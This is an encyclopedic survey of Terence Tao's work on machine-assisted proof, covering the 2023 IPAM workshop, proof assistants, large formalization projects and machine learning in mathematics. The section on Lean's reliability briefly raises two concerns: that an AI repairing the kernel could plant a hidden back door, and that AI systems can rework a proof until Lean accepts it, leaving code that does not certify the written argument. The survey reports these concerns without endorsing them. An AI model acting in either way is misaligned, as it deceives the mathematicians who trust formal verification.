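# Terence Tao's surveys of machine-assisted proof and the 2023 IPAM workshop

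## The 2023 workshop and Tao's classification of the tools

Machine-assisted proof is any use of computers to find, carry out or check part of a mathematical proof. It includes software that manipulates formulas, software that checks an argument line by line, and neural networks that pick out patterns a mathematician might then try to prove. Terence Tao, a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal in 2006 and has worked on subjects including prime numbers, the equations of fluid flow and the reconstruction of MRI images. The journalist Kevin Hartnett wrote in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that by 2024 Tao was the most prominent public voice for machine assistance in mathematics.

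Tao led a week-long workshop on machine-assisted proof in February 2023 at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles, and lectured on the subject over the following months. Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, then surveyed the field for other mathematicians. His order is convenient for introducing the tools.

### The tools

Tao starts with uses of computers that mathematicians have long taken for granted. The oldest is the table of data. Legendre and Gauss studied tables of primes, compiled by hand, and conjectured from them what is now the prime number theorem, which approximates the number of primes below any large number. Mathematicians now use the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences in a similar way. Someone who encounters 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 can look the sequence up and learn that these are the Catalan numbers, which appear throughout combinatorics.

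Scientific computation finds numerical solutions to problems that nobody can solve with a formula. Tao's early example is from the 1920s, when the physicist Hendrik Lorentz assembled a team of human calculators to model the flow of water around the Afsluitdijk, a large dam then being built in the Netherlands. Such work usually involves rounding, which computer algebra systems such as Magma, SageMath and Mathematica can avoid by manipulating formulas exactly. They can keep the square root of 2 as a symbol whose square is exactly 2, whereas a pocket calculator would round it to 1.41421.

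A SAT solver is a program that checks whether a set of constraints on true/false variables can all hold at once. Suppose that A or B must be true, that B must be true whenever A is, and that B must be false. The last two constraints force A to be false, which violates the first, so the three cannot hold together. An SMT solver adds theories such as integer arithmetic, so it can also rule out an integer strictly between 3 and 4. Both kinds of solver can produce a proof certificate, a record of the deduction that a separate, simple program can check. For the constraints on A and B, the certificate would amount to the two-step argument above.

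Tao then describes three kinds of tool that he considers promising new ways to use computers in research. Machine learning means fitting a flexible function, often a neural network, to data so that it predicts new cases. For example, given a table of knots with many measurements for each, a network can learn to predict one measurement from the others. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, is a programming language in which code compiles only if the proof it expresses is valid. In Lean, the line `example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl` compiles, but it fails to compile if the 4 is changed to a 5. Formalization is rewriting a human proof in such a language. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained on text that generates text, code or proofs. GPT-4 can write out a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but it can also write a fluent proof of something false, a failure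 called hallucination.

### Why a computation needs checking

A referee can follow a written argument step by step, but with a computation often has only an output and must decide whether to believe it. Tao gives several reasons for doubt. Replacing a continuous quantity with a discrete approximation introduces numerical error. The code may have a bug, the input data may be inaccurate, and the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions may be faulty. The program may also run correctly but compute the wrong expression, such as a sum from 0 to 99 where the argument needed 1 to 100. Testing the program against its specification won't catch this mistake, because the specification itself is wrong.

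Assia Mahboubi showed at the workshop that graphs can mislead. Tao, who posted short summaries of the talks on the social network Mastodon during the week, noted that standard plotting software can badly misdraw functions that oscillate or grow very fast, because it samples them at too few points. For example, if a program plots sin(100πx) between 0 and 1 from 101 evenly spaced points, the plot is a flat line, because the function is zero at every one of those points. The function actually oscillates fifty times over that interval.

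Mahboubi's remedy was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. One third becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334, and three times one third becomes 0.999 to 1.002, which still contains the true answer. When the method is applied to each strip of the x-axis between two neighbouring sample points, it produces a band that reaches 1 or −1, so the false flat line cannot appear. Tao notes that this takes more running time or memory. Mahboubi also used a formally verified version of interval arithmetic, so a sceptical reader has one less thing to take on faith.

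### The workshop of February 2023

Tao's interest in such checks predated the workshop and came more from collaboration than from fear of error in his own papers. In 2014, on a panel of prize-winning mathematicians, he predicted that hundreds of people might one day work on a single project and that computers might referee the result. Hartnett reports that the moderator and the other panellists were incredulous. Tao had by then taken part in the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009 and in which anyone could contribute to an open problem through blog comments. The project worked up to a point, but a moderator had to check every contribution by hand, and this bottleneck got worse as more people joined. Tao concluded that the model needed some automatic way to verify what strangers sent in.

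IPAM held the workshop from 13 to 17 February 2023. In the announcement, IPAM's *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2023), the organizers said they wanted to bring mathematicians and computer scientists together to explore what these technologies could do for pure mathematics. They wanted "equal representation" from the two communities, and hoped to include people who had built the tools and mathematicians from a range of fields who were curious about them and open to exploration. They also planned to leave ample time for unscheduled conversation.

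Tao was the lead organizer. Hartnett names Kevin Buzzard, then the most visible champion of formal mathematics, as one of his co-organizers, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Past Events* adds two of that university's own researchers, Jeremy Avigad and Marijn Heule. Avigad works on formal mathematics with Lean. Heule is a specialist in SAT solvers. (Buzzard also persuaded Tao to try Lean for himself, which he did that October.)

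Accounts differ slightly on when planning began. Hartnett writes that Tao started organizing in July 2022, seven months before the event, while the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote the report on the workshop for IPAM's *MATHMatters* (2023), says it had been planned for more than a year. Perhaps IPAM approved the idea some time before Tao recruited his team. Either way, planning began before the sudden advance of language models in late 2022, which Ellenberg credits with making the workshop so timely. More than 100 people took part, a record for IPAM since the pandemic.

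Ellenberg divides the participants differently from the announcement, into three groups that had mostly worked separately: machine-learning developers, often from industry; pure mathematicians who used machine learning in their own research; and formalizers, who encode current mathematics in a form that machines can check. Of the fifteen talks Tao summarized in his thread, ten dealt mainly with formal proof or the verification of computations, and five with machine learning, including two on using it to produce formal proofs.

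### What the speakers presented

Andrej Bauer discussed the "invisible" parts of a mathematical statement, which, in Tao's summary, human readers fill in silently and proof assistants can struggle with. Tao's later article gives the example of the expression *a* to the power *b*. A reader works out from context what sort of numbers *a* and *b* are, but a proof assistant may need the author to specify whether they are natural, real or complex. Each kind of number has its own operation of exponentiation, and these operations can treat a case such as 0 to the power 0 differently. The work of formal checking therefore consists partly of specifying details that mathematicians would not think of as steps in the proof.

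Anne Baanen spoke about bringing results from computer algebra software, such as SageMath, into a proof assistant. The example was a class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails in a given number system. (Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, with *a* and *b* integers, 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and the class number of this system is 2.) The approach is attractive because an answer is often harder to find than to check. A computer algebra system can use any method to find the factors of a large number, and the proof assistant only has to multiply them to check the result.

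The hand-over was not entirely smooth. Tao noted that the kernel, the core program that does the final checking in a proof assistant, sometimes required two quantities to be equal by definition when Baanen could show only that they were provably equal. Nobody would distinguish the two on paper, but in a standard Lean example, the equation *n* + 0 = *n* holds for a natural number *n* by the definition of addition, whereas 0 + *n* = *n* takes a short proof by induction.

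Haniel Barbosa demonstrated SMT solvers and discussed their role in proof assistants. These solvers can prove or disprove many statements automatically, which could save a formalizer much tedious work. But an SMT solver is a large, complex program, so the doubts about bugs described above apply to it too. If the solver records its reasoning in a sufficiently detailed proof certificate, a proof assistant can check each step, and nobody has to trust the solver.

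In *Deep learning in interactive theorem proving*, Jason Rute (2023) promised an overview of the use of neural networks to search for formal proofs, including how the difficulties connect with those of machine learning as a whole. According to Tao, some of the attempts Rute described drew on an analogy with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The analogy treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a single step of reasoning, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove. The proof assistant rejects illegal moves and recognizes a win, which gives the network a reliable signal to learn from.

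Tony Wu, from Google, came closest to the idea that Tao later put at the centre of his article. In the work Wu presented, a language model wrote an informal proof of a competition problem, and a second system, an autoformalizer, translated it into a formal proof that a machine could check. Tao noted reasonable success rates at high-school level. Ellenberg was struck that formal mathematics, unlike most fields in which people were trying out language models, has "robust barriers" against hallucination. He is right about the proofs, but the barrier is weaker for the statements, since an autoformalizer that mistranslates the problem can still produce a valid proof of a different statement.

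Other speakers discussed uses of formal proof besides catching errors. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalized in that language. It had more than a million lines of code from more than 200 contributors, according to the abstract of *The Lean proof assistant* (de Moura, 2023). The talk drew Tao's attention to the very large collaborations that become possible when Lean verifies each contribution and no colleague has to review or trust it. Polymath had lacked such verification. Patrick Massot demonstrated a prototype that turned a Lean proof into a web page where readers could choose how much detail to see. Marc Lackenby and Adam Wagner presented uses of machine learning in knot theory and graph theory.

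IPAM recorded the talks and put them online, except for Wednesday's panel discussion with Emily Riehl, Akshay Venkatesh and Sophie Morel on the future of mathematical research, teaching and publishing. The organizers left it unrecorded so that people would speak more candidly. In his thread, Tao reports only that the answers mixed pessimism and optimism.

### From the workshop to the article

Two months later, on 13 April 2023, Tao presented the material in a lecture, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (Tao, 2023), at the fortieth-anniversary symposium of SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. In the abstract, he begins by saying that mathematicians have relied on computers for centuries to make calculations and conjectures, and ends by promising to speculate about the future.

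Tao also helped plan a second workshop, held in June for the US National Academies. The proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (National Academies, 2023), list him as one of nine members of the planning committee, chaired by Petros Koumoutsakos of Harvard. Ellenberg was also on the committee, as was Heather Macbeth, who had spoken at IPAM. The agenda (National Academies, 2023) lists Tao as moderator of sessions on the mathematical foundations of machine learning, on the concentration of machine-learning capabilities and the open-source alternatives, and on the barriers to progress. Ownership of the best models had not been part of IPAM's announcement, but Tao returns to it in his article when he remarks on experiments that depend on costly and often proprietary systems.

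The article's manuscript is dated 8 June 2024, and the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published it in January 2025. Tao acknowledges in the article that many of his examples came from the IPAM workshop. He also remarks that the subject is scattered across mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that efforts to build a single community around it are recent, so the article can be read as a continuation of the workshop.

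Tao has continued to lecture under nearly the same title. Caltech announced his lecture *Machine Assisted Proof* (Tao, 2026) for 22 May 2026, with the same abstract as in April 2023. His undated IPAM lecture, *Machine assistance and the future of research mathematics*, has a new abstract that emphasizes proof assistants, language models, online collaboration and the interactions between them.

### How the tools fit together

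Tao's division into established and newer tools is loose, and it reflects how mathematicians use them. They already use the established tools routinely, while the newer ones have found only niche applications. Some of the categories are closely related, since Tao describes language models as a kind of machine learning and SAT solvers as relatives of computer algebra systems. Age doesn't cleanly separate the two groups, because mathematicians had used a proof assistant to check the four-colour theorem by 2005.

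The workshop's organizers had classified the tools differently. IPAM's announcement starts with formal methods, meaning algorithms that act on formal languages and formal representations of knowledge. These include proof assistants, automated reasoning systems (including SAT solvers), computer algebra systems, and systems for representing knowledge and storing data. The announcement gives machine learning one sentence, as a source of new mathematical results, and has no entry for language models. By April 2023 Tao's lecture abstract included "generative AI", and the article has separate sections on proof assistants, machine learning, and language models. It gives the older tools only a few paragraphs in the introduction.

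Tao finds the possibility of combining the tools, so that one makes up for the weakness of another, "particularly intriguing." The table below collects the main pairings he suggests throughout the article.

| Tool | Weakness | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical computation | Rounding errors and instability | Interval arithmetic |
| Machine learning | No strong guarantee of accuracy; opaque predictions | Rigorous proof of whatever the model suggests |
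| Language models | Hallucination; unreliable arithmetic | Proof assistants and computer algebra systems |
| Proof assistants | Slow, laborious formalization | Language models and SMT solvers for the routine steps |
| Specialized software in general | Needs programming skill | A language model as a plain-language interface |

The pairing of language models with proof assistants appears twice because each helps the other. In the loop Tao describes, the model must write its proof in the language of a proof assistant, which tries to compile it and returns any error messages to the model for another attempt. A hallucinated step will not compile, so it cannot remain in the finished proof. The model, in turn, writes the small, tedious lemmas that take up so much of the formalizer's work. In mid-2024 Tao thought the method suitable for short proofs of simple statements, and he described many of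 the combinations as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

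## Tools that calculate and check: computer algebra, SAT solvers and proof assistants

Most scientific software uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds away the rest after each operation. One rounding does little harm, but a long calculation may contain billions of them, and the program gives no bound on their combined effect. If a proof needs some quantity to be positive and the program prints 0.0003, the true value could still be negative. Interval arithmetic, the method Mahboubi presented at IPAM, can determine the sign by computing a range that contains the true value. A range of 0.0002 to 0.0004 proves that the quantity is positive. If the range includes zero, as −0.001 to 0.002 does, the sign is still unknown, and the mathematician has to carry more digits or divide the problem into smaller pieces. These steps account for much of the extra running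 time and memory.

Tao would like many more calculations to come with a guarantee of correctness. Papers on partial differential equations often include pages of standard inequalities to bound an integral. Tao notes that these passages are tedious to referee, prone to sign errors and not very enlightening, and he suggests that a link to a proof certificate could one day replace them. SAT solvers already produce certificates, though some are enormous.

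### The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that it is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825.

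They gave each number *n* one true/false variable, *x*ₙ, which is true if *n* is red and false if it is blue. Each triple then contributes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are:

- *x*₃ or *x*₄ or *x*₅ (the three are not all blue)
- not *x*₃ or not *x*₄ or not *x*₅ (the three are not all red)

A colouring is acceptable exactly when it satisfies every clause. If a number belongs to only one triple, its colour can be chosen last to suit the other two, so Heule and colleagues dropped that triple and repeated the process until no such numbers remained. For the range up to 7,825, this left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Since red and blue are interchangeable, they also fixed the colour of one number in advance, 2,520, which occurs in the most triples.

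The solver works out the consequences of each choice of colours. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, the triple 5, 12, 13 forces 13 to be red. When these steps force a number to be both colours, the solver abandons that set of choices and records a new clause ruling it out. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, then split those into billions of smaller ones, and a cluster of 800 processor cores finished in about two days. Tao gives the computing time as 4 CPU-years.

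One example is enough to prove the theorem's claim about 7,824, and a computer can check that colouring against every triple in about a second. The claim about 7,825 requires a proof that none of the 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings works. The solver's record of its deductions came to almost 200 terabytes, which Heule and colleagues compressed into a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof and check it. They describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and a reader can't learn from this one why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number.

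Tao adds that these solvers do not scale past a certain point, because satisfiability is NP-complete. Each extra variable can double the number of combinations, and no known method avoids such growth in every case. The Pythagorean problem was feasible partly because good heuristics split it into short cases.

### How a proof assistant checks a step

Many proofs combine computation with reasoning that is hard to express in true/false variables. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, relied on a list of 1,834 graphs. Software could confirm that each graph had one required property, but Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, had to check by hand that the list was complete enough. She worked through hundreds of pages of microfiche, which contained several errors, all fixable. In the 1990s another group reduced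 the list to 633 graphs and had computers check all the cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner formalized the theorem in Coq, so a machine also checked the reasoning around the cases.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), which Tao co-wrote, explains how Lean checks a proof. The user writes in a rich programming language, often with the help of tactics, small programs that search for the next step. Lean translates the result into a much simpler core language, where a proof is a tree of deductions from axioms and earlier theorems. Lean's kernel then checks the tree. For example, if a proof applies the theorem "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" to the number 6, the tree must contain a proof that 6 is even, and the kernel confirms that this is what the theorem requires. A complicated or even faulty tactic can do little harm, because the kernel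 rejects a wrong deduction wherever it came from.

Tao finds that the "obvious" parts of an argument can take longer to formalize than the important ones, because mathematicians leave out steps on paper that a formal proof must include. Nobody would write out the proof that 6 is even, for example. The exponentiation example from the previous section is another case, as is the product of three sets. The product (*A* × *B*) × *C* contains objects of the form ((*a*, *b*), *c*), while *A* × (*B* × *C*) contains objects of the form (*a*, (*b*, *c*)). Mathematicians treat both as the triple (*a*, *b*, *c*) and move between them without comment. In most formalizations they are different objects, so the person formalizing the proof has to construct a translation and show that each statement about one version still holds for the other.

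Good formalizers do more than transcribe proofs. In *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, Macbeth (2023) told the IPAM workshop that formalizing a proof often both makes it more abstract and adds calculation.

### How long formalization takes

Tao's article uses four projects to show the cost.

| Theorem | Proof to formalize | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Computer-assisted, with hundreds of cases | Gonthier and Werner | Finished in 2005 |
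| Kepler conjecture | Very complicated and computer-assisted | 22 | 11 years |
| Liquid tensor experiment | 10 pages, with enormous prerequisites | A large collaboration | About 18 months |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture | 33 pages, largely self-contained | About 20 | 3 weeks |

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers usually stack fruit. Thomas Hales, who proved it with Samuel Ferguson in 1998, expected formalizing the proof to take twenty years. The liquid tensor experiment began when Peter Scholze asked for a check of a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved in condensed mathematics, a new approach to combining algebra with topology.

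By these figures, the liquid tensor experiment took more than eighty times as long per page as the Freiman–Ruzsa project. Most of that gap comes from the background mathematics each proof needed. According to SLMath's *The Promise of Computer-Assisted Mathematics* (2023), the foundations of Scholze's field were not yet in Lean, so the volunteers had to build them before starting on the main theorem. The Freiman–Ruzsa proof needed little beyond basic probability theory.

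For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to the de Bruijn factor, which Tao defines as the difficulty of writing a correct formal proof divided by that of writing a correct informal one. A long delay may mean only that a library was missing, and later projects can reuse that library once someone has built it. Calendar time also doesn't reflect how many people worked on a project or how many hours each of them spent. In mid-2024, Tao estimated the factor at about 20 and dropping. He saw no fundamental obstacle to its falling below one, which would make a correct formal proof easier to write than a correct informal one, and he thought this would transform mathematics.

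### Tao learns Lean

Tao's estimate came partly from experience. On 9 October 2023 he announced that he would finally learn Lean, and he chose to formalize his own ten-page paper on Maclaurin's inequality, a statement about averages of products, as an exercise. According to Hartnett, Tao hoped to finish in a week but took nearly a month. He had to search Mathlib for a lemma to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

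Three days after Tao finished, he and Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted their proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set whose pairwise sums coincide unusually often must have a lot of algebraic structure. For example, adding pairs of different numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 17 different sums, whereas ten random numbers usually give about 45. Tao's co-authors were not keen to learn Lean, so on 13 November he asked in an online chat group for volunteers to help formalize the proof.

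Within a day Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, had drafted a blueprint dividing the proof into 13 sections. Tao broke these down further into lemmas with proofs of about five lines, compared with perhaps twenty lines in an ordinary paper. Each lemma had an exact statement, so a volunteer could prove it without understanding the rest, and someone else could use it before the proof existed. On 22 November he posted the 22 remaining lemmas for people to claim. Six days later he suggested one more small task, and Kim Morrison finished it in 46 minutes. By then Tao was writing little code himself. In his article he calls this role "project manager". Michael Harris has objected to this model of mathematical work.

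Tao was encouraged that someone with modest Lean skills could lead such a project. Johan Commelin, who directed the Mathlib initiative, doubted that this would apply to other projects, since this one's high profile had attracted so much help. He also asked how formalizers would get credit, since hiring committees did not usually recognize this kind of work. Tao replied that he would gladly mention contributions in letters of reference, which would help his own volunteers but not those who work for less famous organizers.

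### The Equational Theories Project

The Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers already had a proof to follow. Tao made the larger claim that automatic checking would let strangers discover new results together, and in September 2024 he started the Equational Theories Project to test that claim.

The project asked which laws about magmas imply which others. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set and need not obey any particular law. The commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, does not imply the associative law, and rock, paper, scissors gives a counterexample. Let *x* ◇ *y* be the winner of *x* against *y*, or *x* in a tie. This operation is commutative, but (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

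Up to relabelling, 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. Hartnett reports that the volunteers settled more than 99% of them within days. After a month, 238 remained, then 138 by late November, about 30 at the new year and four at the end of March. Bolan and colleagues date the completion to 14 April 2025.

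Progress was fast at first because a single small magma can refute thousands of implications at once, and 524 magmas with at most four elements refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false ones. Most of the true implications followed from others, since if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automated theorem provers could find most of these proofs. But perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

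In the final map, 37% of the implications are true and 63% are false. In a later extension of the project to finite magmas, one question is still open, along with its mirror image, in which the order of the operation is reversed. The formal checking also has a small gap, because Lean verified only a generating set of results, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the other implications from it.

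Tao's claim largely held up, since more than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another, and nobody had to trust a stranger's proof. The organizers still had to review definitions, assign tasks and repair the software that ran the checks, and Bolan and colleagues admit that having too few maintainers led to some poor early design choices. But the organizers had automated the list of claimed tasks, which Tao had kept by hand for the Freiman–Ruzsa project.

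It is unclear whether the mathematics was worth the effort. Buzzard found the social experiment fascinating but the content boring. John Baez, a mathematician who has worked extensively on cohomology, called it "a colossal waste of time", though he conceded that he felt the same about college football. Tao later asked Baez about "magma cohomology", a tool the contributors had developed for building counterexamples. Group cohomology helps to describe how a group can be enlarged, and the new version does something similar for magmas that obey a given law. Baez had never seen it before, which supports Tao's point that this kind of exploration can turn up new ideas, though it doesn't show that those ideas are important. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) applies the project's approach to another family of laws, a modest sign of wider use.

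### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Buzzard's own project was to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Tao's article cites Buzzard's estimate that this would take at least five years. Buzzard started the community effort in 2024. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced that Claude had completed a formalization in Lean in 11 days.

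The run lasted from 7 to 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but contributed no mathematics during the run, and their only Lean code was a single line stating the theorem. Dozens of copies of Claude proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They followed Andrew Wiles's argument in a simplified published version and proved its deep ingredients only in the special cases they needed. They also relied on earlier human work, following the blueprint of Buzzard's project for the opening steps and adapting 106 files from that project and one other.

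Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped working together well. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built largely at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, which people and AI agents can work on in parallel. This structure is close to Tao's blueprint. Agents also checked whether statements were true before others tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

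The Fermat project was the largest of many such projects. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Hales (2026) writes that autoformalization became practical in 2026. In autoformalization, an AI reads a paper and produces the formal proof. In January, Josef Urban reported formalizing much of a standard topology textbook in two weeks. In March, the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions. For comparison, Hales estimates that people spent about 20 work-years on the Kepler conjecture.

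These projects bear on Tao's prediction about the de Bruijn factor. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, takes an old rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page and supposes that a research page is twenty times harder. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow would have needed 132,800 hours of human work to formalize, whereas OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The comparison is rough, because the factor of twenty is a guess and Cook compares a person's working hours with elapsed time on an unstated number of machines. Claude's Fermat proof used about six billion tokens of output, and most of its code is not in a form that Mathlib would accept. Still, measured in human labour, the de Bruijn factor for these projects is far below one.

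Tao wrote in 2024 that formalizing a significant fraction of new papers as they appeared was not feasible. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Buzzard, who introduced the piece, said he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024. Commelin's worry about famous organizers also matters less when a project no longer has to attract volunteers.

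### How reliable is Lean?

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. He distinguishes Lean's logic from the program that implements it. The logic is a form of type theory, which avoids paradoxes by making the expressions that cause them ungrammatical. Hales finds some reassurance in the work of Werner, who showed in 1997 how to translate between a version of this theory and ordinary set theory with some additional axioms. Because of this translation, an inconsistency in one would carry over to the other.

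On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction, and hence any statement. According to the Lean release notes (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar had found a separate one there and could exploit both together. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote that his team pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report (postmortem excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Further fixes followed, including one for a bogus proof that Lean and nanoda had both accepted because of the same kind of mistake.

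AI models have helped to find these bugs, but their involvement also worries Hales. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he asks how anyone could show that an AI involved in scanning or repairing the kernel had not left a hidden flaw or a back door. Lean's developers plan to invest in more independent checkers, which should help if different people write them and the same model doesn't repair them all.

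Other failures lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut pieces out of text. Lean's logical definition said that a slice taken far beyond the end of a text was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A user could derive a contradiction from the two results and use it to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. A reader can detect this by having Lean list the proof's axioms, because running compiled code inside a proof adds an extra one. Claude's Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms. It also passed two external checkers, one of which confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib.

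The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the author meant, so it can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, since Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this mistake quickly. Mistakes are much harder to spot in the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that the company Axiom recently formalized, because its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

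In his article, Tao mentioned the risk that a formal statement might not match the intended one, but he judged this unlikely, especially if the formal proof closely follows the human one. AI systems need not follow the human proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it, and they report that OpenAI's formal proof about fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But the Lean code does not certify the written argument, so a mathematician who wants to build on that argument has to check it separately.

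## Tools that learn from data: neural networks and language models

Training fits a neural network to data, but it does not produce anything like a proof certificate. Tao points out that there is usually no strong guarantee that a prediction is right, especially for an input unlike the training data, and that it is hard to extract a reason for the prediction. Both are drawbacks in mathematical research, where people want rigorous proof and an intuitive understanding of the argument. Tao's answer is to have a more reliable method check what the network suggests.

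### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a knotted string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved or stretched. Invariants come from very different areas of mathematics, and the relationships between them are not obvious. In 2021 Alex Davies, András Juhász, Marc Lackenby and Nenad Tomašev used a neural network to look for a connection between an invariant called the signature and a group of geometric invariants.

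The signature is an integer. To compute it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot and record in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface link with one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, the matrix can have rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2.

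The geometric invariants come from the space around the knot. For most knots this space has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. This geometry gives the knot a volume and many other measurements. Two of them describe a thin tube around the knot. The meridional translation *μ* is the displacement from going once around the tube the short way, and the longitudinal translation *λ* is the displacement from going once along its length. Both displacements lie in a plane, so complex numbers can represent them.

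Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from about two dozen hyperbolic invariants, using nearly two million knots from a database and another million they generated at random. It predicted the signature with high accuracy, which suggested a relationship, but the function it had learned was too opaque to show what the relationship was. They then used saliency analysis, which measures how strongly each input influences the prediction. Only three inputs mattered much: *λ* and the real and imaginary parts of *μ*.

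With three inputs left, the researchers could look at scatterplots. They combined the three into one number, the slope, which is the real part of *λ*/*μ*, and saw that the signature σ was roughly half of it. Their first conjecture was that the volume limits the error. For some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, every hyperbolic knot *K* would satisfy

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂.

Further numerical work refuted this. Lackenby told the IPAM workshop, in Tao's summary, that the counterexamples were sparse and the training data had missed them. The theorem that Davies and colleagues eventually proved is

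|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³,

where *c* is a constant and inj(*K*), the injectivity radius, is roughly half the length of the shortest loop in the surrounding space that cannot shrink to a point. Heavily twisted knots can have very short loops of this kind. That makes the right-hand side large, so the theorem leaves room for the knots that broke the first conjecture.

A commenter on Tao's workshop thread objected that other statistical techniques would also have found the relation, with less labour and expense. That may well be true, since there were only two dozen numerical inputs. But a formula found by ordinary statistics would also have needed a proof, so the objection is more about the choice of tool than about how Tao used it.

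The knot project also had unusually good data. Tao notes that many machine-learning methods need a large collection of examples in a standard format, and that fields such as partial differential equations have no such database. Geordie Williamson stressed at the workshop that the choice of format also matters. For example, the last digit of a number in base ten shows whether it is even, but in base three this depends on all the digits.

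### Searching for counterexamples

Adam Wagner's program generates its own examples, so it needs no database. He used reinforcement learning, in which a network produces candidates, receives a score for each and adjusts itself to produce more like the best ones. The candidates were graphs (collections of points with some pairs joined by edges), and the score measured how close each graph came to violating a conjecture.

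One of the conjectures was that, in any connected graph with *n* points, the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix of connections plus the largest number of edges that share no endpoints is at least √(*n* − 1) + 1. Wagner's program found a counterexample with 19 points. An example of that size is easy to check by hand. It has two hubs, each joined to eight points of its own, and one further point joined to both hubs. The largest eigenvalue is √10 and at most two edges can avoid sharing an endpoint, so the total is about 5.16, while the conjecture requires at least about 5.24.

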